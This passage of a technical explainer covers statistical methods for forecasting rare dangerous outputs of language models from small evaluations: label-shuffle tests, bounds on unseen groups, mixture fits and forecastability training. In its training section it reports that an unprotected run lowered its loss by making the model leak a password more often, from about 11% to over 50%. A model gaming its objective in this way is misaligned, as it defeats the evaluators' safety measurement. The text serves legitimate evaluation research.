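2. Split them by the attribute, fit a line to each class from the same threshold, and add up the forecasts.
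3. Divide this total by the forecast from the single line. Call the result the rise.
4. Shuffle the attribute among the prompts above the threshold and repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times.
5. Count how many shuffles give a rise at least as large as the real one. With c such shuffles out of 999, the p-value is (c + 1)/1,000.

If the attribute is unrelated to how far scores exceed the threshold, the real labels are statistically equivalent to a random shuffle, so the p-value is valid for any sample size and tail shape. A small p-value indicates that the classes have different tails, so the category contains a mixture.

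The shuffle should include only the prompts above the threshold. Suppose prompts in Latin letters pass the threshold twice as often as others but have the same tail rate above it. A single line describes this category correctly, but shuffling all its prompts could raise a false alarm.

The score at which the evaluator compares the forecasts doesn't have to be the real target. Far out, one unusually flat line dominates the total and the test loses power. In the running example, comparing forecasts at t = 6 works better than at t = 10. (If the evaluator estimates the rates from average excesses, the distance from the threshold should still be more than twice the largest average excess, or a real difference can lower the total instead of raising it.)

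A rough normal approximation gives the amount of data needed for a success rate of four in five at the 5% level.

| Check | Scores needed above t = 3 | Test prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the excesses, no labels | about 900 | about 300,000 |
| Attribute that splits traffic in half, one half holding all the danger | about 600 | about 200,000 |
| Attribute that marks 2% of traffic, half of it dangerous | about 130 | about 40,000 |
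| Attribute unrelated to danger | no number is enough | no number is enough |

A good attribute makes the mixture much easier to detect, but even the best one here needs about twelve times as many prompts as the Gumbel-tail fit. The last row shows why a category can still contain a mixture when the test doesn't detect one. If every class contains the same mixture, shuffling the labels changes nothing, however large the line's error is.

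An evaluator who tries twenty attributes should expect one false alarm at the 5% level, and can avoid it by comparing the largest rise among the twenty with the largest rise among them in each shuffle. If the test contains 25 rewrites of each request, as in the experiment by Angell and colleagues, the prompts aren't independent. To test an attribute of the request, such as its topic, the evaluator should then shuffle whole requests, keeping each request's rewrites together.

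### How common an unseen group could be

All of these checks use only the scores in the sample. Engelke and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, there is no information about regions without data, so any statistical guarantee there depends on assumptions. We can, however, calculate how large a group could be and still be missed by the sample.

The probability that m random prompts miss a group with a share ε of traffic, about exp(−mε), is 5% when mε = log 20 ≈ 3. An evaluator who finds no member of a group among m prompts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its share is below about

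3/m

With 10,000 prompts, the bound is 3 in 10,000. The same bound applies to scores, so if none of the 10,000 prompts scores above t = 10, up to 3 in 10,000 deployed prompts could still do so. The true share in the running example is one in 2.2 million, about 660 times smaller. To lower the bound to that share by sampling alone, the evaluator would need about 6.6 million prompts with no score above t = 10.

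A forecast of one in 2.2 million from 10,000 prompts therefore depends on the assumption that no missed group contributes many prompts that high, and the data can't support that assumption.

Sorting prompts into categories can make this bound look worse than it is. Suppose there are K equal categories with m/K test prompts each, and none of the prompts belongs to the group. The upper bound on the group's share of each category, calculated separately, is 3K/m. The traffic-weighted average of these bounds is also 3K/m. With 10,000 prompts and twenty categories, that is 60 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

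The sum is too pessimistic because it assumes that the test was unlucky in every category at once. Let εₖ be the group's share of category k, and suppose the evaluator samples categories in proportion to traffic, so that category k gets mwₖ prompts. The probability that all the samples miss the group is about

exp(−Σₖ mwₖεₖ) = exp(−mε)

which depends only on the group's share of all traffic. The joint bound is still 3/m, whatever the number of categories and however the group is spread among them.

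Sampling categories out of proportion to their traffic weakens the joint bound. If category k has a share wₖ of traffic and gets mₖ test prompts, the bound is 3 times the largest value of wₖ/mₖ, because in the worst case the whole group is in the category with the fewest test prompts relative to its traffic. For example, if the evaluator uses half of the 10,000 prompts on a category with 2% of traffic, the other 98% of traffic gets only 5,000 prompts, and the bound rises from 3 to about 6 in 10,000.

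Separate bounds are still right for claims about a single category. An evaluator who tests 500 Bangla prompts can't rule out a group that makes up 0.6% of Bangla traffic, even if the bound for all traffic is much lower. For 95% confidence that twenty such claims all hold, each bound rises to about 1.2%.

All of these bounds assume that the test prompts are a random sample of deployment traffic, which invented or translated prompts are not.

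### Replacing the line with a curve

A generalized Pareto tail is the simplest remedy for curvature, but its shape is hard to estimate from few scores. Bias-reduced methods go further and model how the tail approaches its final form. One version that Beirlant and colleagues describe is for power-law tails, but taking the exponential of every score turns a straight tail into a power law. In terms of the original scores, the share of exceeding prompts that score more than y above the threshold becomes

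exp(−ry) · (1 + δ(exp(−by) − 1))

where r is the tail rate that the curve eventually reaches, δ measures how far the tail departs from it at the threshold, and b how fast the departure fades.

This formula exactly describes a mixture of two straight tails. If r is the dangerous group's rate, b the difference between the two groups' rates and δ the benign share of the survivors, multiplying out the formula gives the two exponentials. In the running example at t = 3, r = 1, b = 1 and δ = 0.83. A bias-reduced fit can therefore, in principle, recover the dangerous tail without labels.

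The corrected estimate is noisier. If the evaluator already knows ρ = −b/r, the variance of the estimated shape in large samples at high thresholds is ((1 − ρ)/ρ)² times that of the simple fit. The variance is four times as large in the running example, where ρ = −1, nine times as large with ρ = −0.5, and twenty-five times as large with ρ = −0.25. Groups with similar tail rates are therefore the hardest to correct for. But the corrected estimates stay stable over a wider range of thresholds, so the evaluator can use more scores.

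Beirlant and colleagues also propose versions that learn the form of the departure from the data instead of assuming it. They note that one version takes a lot of computation and that its theoretical properties are hard to study. All of these fits address curvature, but none of them addresses missed groups.

### Fitting two groups at once

The evaluator can also model the mixture explicitly. In *Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models*, Bee and Santi (2025) combine a log-normal distribution for ordinary values with a generalized Pareto distribution for large ones. They developed the model for data such as insurance losses. It uses all the data, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a threshold.

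The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm fits the model by repeating two steps. It calculates the probability that each observation belongs to each component, then refits both components using those probabilities as weights. An evaluator could use the final probabilities to find and read the prompts most likely to come from the second component. On simulated data and car insurance claims, the model fitted about as well as two established alternatives and was easier to estimate.

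The tail of a rare dangerous group is hard to estimate without labels because the scores give little information about which prompts belong to it. Suppose the evaluator in the running example fits two exponentials to all 3,390 scores, and both tails really are exponential. By the standard large-sample approximation, the estimated tail rate of the dangerous group has a standard error of about 1.4, which is larger than the rate itself. With labels for the 34 dangerous prompts, the standard error would be about 0.17. To match that without labels, the evaluator would need about 64 times as many prompts.

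Small samples also bias the estimates. Langevin (2026), in *Bias-Reduced Estimation of Finite Mixtures*, shows that the usual maximum-likelihood fit can be badly wrong when the components overlap, even if the model is correct. A sample contains a few extreme values by chance, and the likelihood can be highest when one component describes only those values and the other describes the rest.

In one simulation, Langevin mixed two normal distributions in equal parts, each with a standard deviation of 1, with means of −0.25 and 0.25. The average error in the estimated means and standard deviations tended to grow with the sample size, up to the largest sample of 10,000. When the means were −0.75 and 0.75, the errors fell sharply as the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000. Estimates for mixtures of two exponentials were better, but the estimated means and shares could still be heavily biased in small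 and medium samples when the components were too similar.

Tail forecasts are especially vulnerable to this bias because the component fitted to a few extreme scores determines the forecast. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that a category contains a dangerous group when its tail is straight.

Extra information about each observation helps separate the groups. Langevin proposes using other variables as well as the outcome to assign each observation outright to its most likely group, then fitting each group separately. In simulations with two groups and 500 individuals observed five times each, using five extra variables brought the share of wrong assignments close to zero in at least 95% of runs. On healthcare spending data, the method's prediction error on new cases was about 18% lower than that of the best standard mixture fit.

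For prompts, the extra variables could be numerical representations of the text. They would help only if dangerous prompts differ from benign ones in the text, which is doubtful when the difference lies in the user's unstated intent. Mixture fits address curvature, but they can describe a rare group only if some of its prompts are in the sample.

### A common threshold and a stated allowance

Using one threshold for all categories prevents the extra error from lower thresholds, but it leaves small categories with too few scores to fit a line. A compromise is to fit a separate line for a category only if the label test, applied to all traffic, shows that its tail differs, and to pool the rest. The narrow category in the running example would be the first to qualify. This compromise reduces the error from curvature but doesn't remove it, and a category that qualifies by chance will have a forecast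 that is too high.

Correcting the Gumbel-tail method's upward bias makes forecasts more accurate when the tail is straight. When the tail flattens, the bias partly offsets the underestimate, so correcting only the bias lowers a forecast that is already too low.

None of this deals with missed groups, but an evaluator can add an allowance for them to the forecast. If a missed group could have a share of up to 3/m, and a fraction a of its prompts would score above the target, the allowance is 3a/m.

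The allowance depends almost entirely on a, the fraction of the missed group's prompts that score above t. Suppose there are 10,000 test prompts, a deployment of a billion prompts, and t = 10. If the missed group resembled the dangerous group in the running example, a would be exp(−10) and the allowance would be about 14 prompts. If every prompt in the group scored above 10, as might happen with a working jailbreak, the allowance would be 300,000. It would stay below the true number of 456 only if fewer than one in 660 of the group's prompts scored above 10.

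An allowance therefore shows readers which assumption the forecast depends on, though it doesn't make the forecast more precise. Developers can then look for evidence about that assumption, for instance by paying people to search for jailbreaks. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous in itself, even during an evaluation.

### Training the model to be forecastable

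The remaining remedy changes the model instead of the forecast. For a given set of prompts, the shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model to make a straight line fit the tail better. They call this *forecastability training*.

At each step, they randomly split a large set of scored prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the usual line to the top test scores and compare it with the highest deployment scores. The training loss is

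Σⱼ wⱼ · (forecast for rank j − actual score at rank j)²

summed over the deployment ranks that lie beyond the test data. The weights wⱼ make each order of magnitude of deployment size count equally. Because the loss depends smoothly on the model's parameters, ordinary gradient descent can reduce it.

A model could also lower this loss by becoming more dangerous, for example by raising its test scores until the line reaches the worst deployment prompt. This happened in a run that used one fixed split and had no protection against it. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a password on held-out data rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore uses a mask, which lets a prompt's score influence training only when the change would lower that score. Because the same parameters determine every prompt's score, a masked score can still rise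 as a side effect.

The main tests used the two settings built to contain rare dangerous groups, the password game and the grid with traps. The table shows the factor by which squared forecast error fell on held-out data. *Calibration* leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction, fitted on the training data, to its forecasts. *Direct training* lowers the risk, or raises the agent's reward, without regard to the forecast.

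| Method | Password game | Grid with traps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration only | below 6 | 6 |
| Direct training | below 6 | 15 |
| Direct training and calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

Reducing squared error 60-fold makes the typical error about eight times smaller. In the grid, forecastability training did better than ordinary reward training only after calibration.

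Masked training can reduce the forecast error without straightening the tail, because it can also squeeze the scores closer together, which shrinks every error. Like direct training, it lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. To separate straightening from compression, Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the trained scores to roughly their original spread in a harder version of the game. The mask had reduced the squared error by a factor of 185, but after rescaling, the error was about five times larger than before training. By this measure, the whole gain came from compression. They treat the rescaled figure as a diagnostic because other ways of discounting compression would give other values.

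A second version of the training limits how far scores can move from their original values and how much their spread can change. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on real prompts marked as toxic. Most of the gain remained after rescaling (3.5 and 3.2). The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 held-out sets of toxic prompts. Each of those sets also contained some prompt that became riskier, by up to a factor of ten in probability.

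For hidden mixtures, the advantage of this approach over the other remedies is that it can reduce both curvature and the error from missed groups without anyone having to label the groups. If a rare group appears in the training data, the loss penalises scores from it that lie far above the line, and training can pull them down. The forecast then works for a new password even when the small test set for that password contains none of the dangerous prompts.

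However, the group must appear in the training data, and the developer must score deployment-sized sets of prompts for training. The method is useful mainly when the developer needs many later forecasts from small tests.

The evidence also comes from small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and from language-model scores that depend on a single word. Training could have taught the models to leak the password later in the reply, but the trained 4-billion-parameter model never leaked it in 8,064 longer replies. In the first training runs on toxic prompts, both the masked method and direct training left the models unable to give normal replies, but the second version avoided this. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords, grids and prompt sets only of the kinds they had trained on, so their results don't show whether the forecast would also improve for a group that was missing from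 training.
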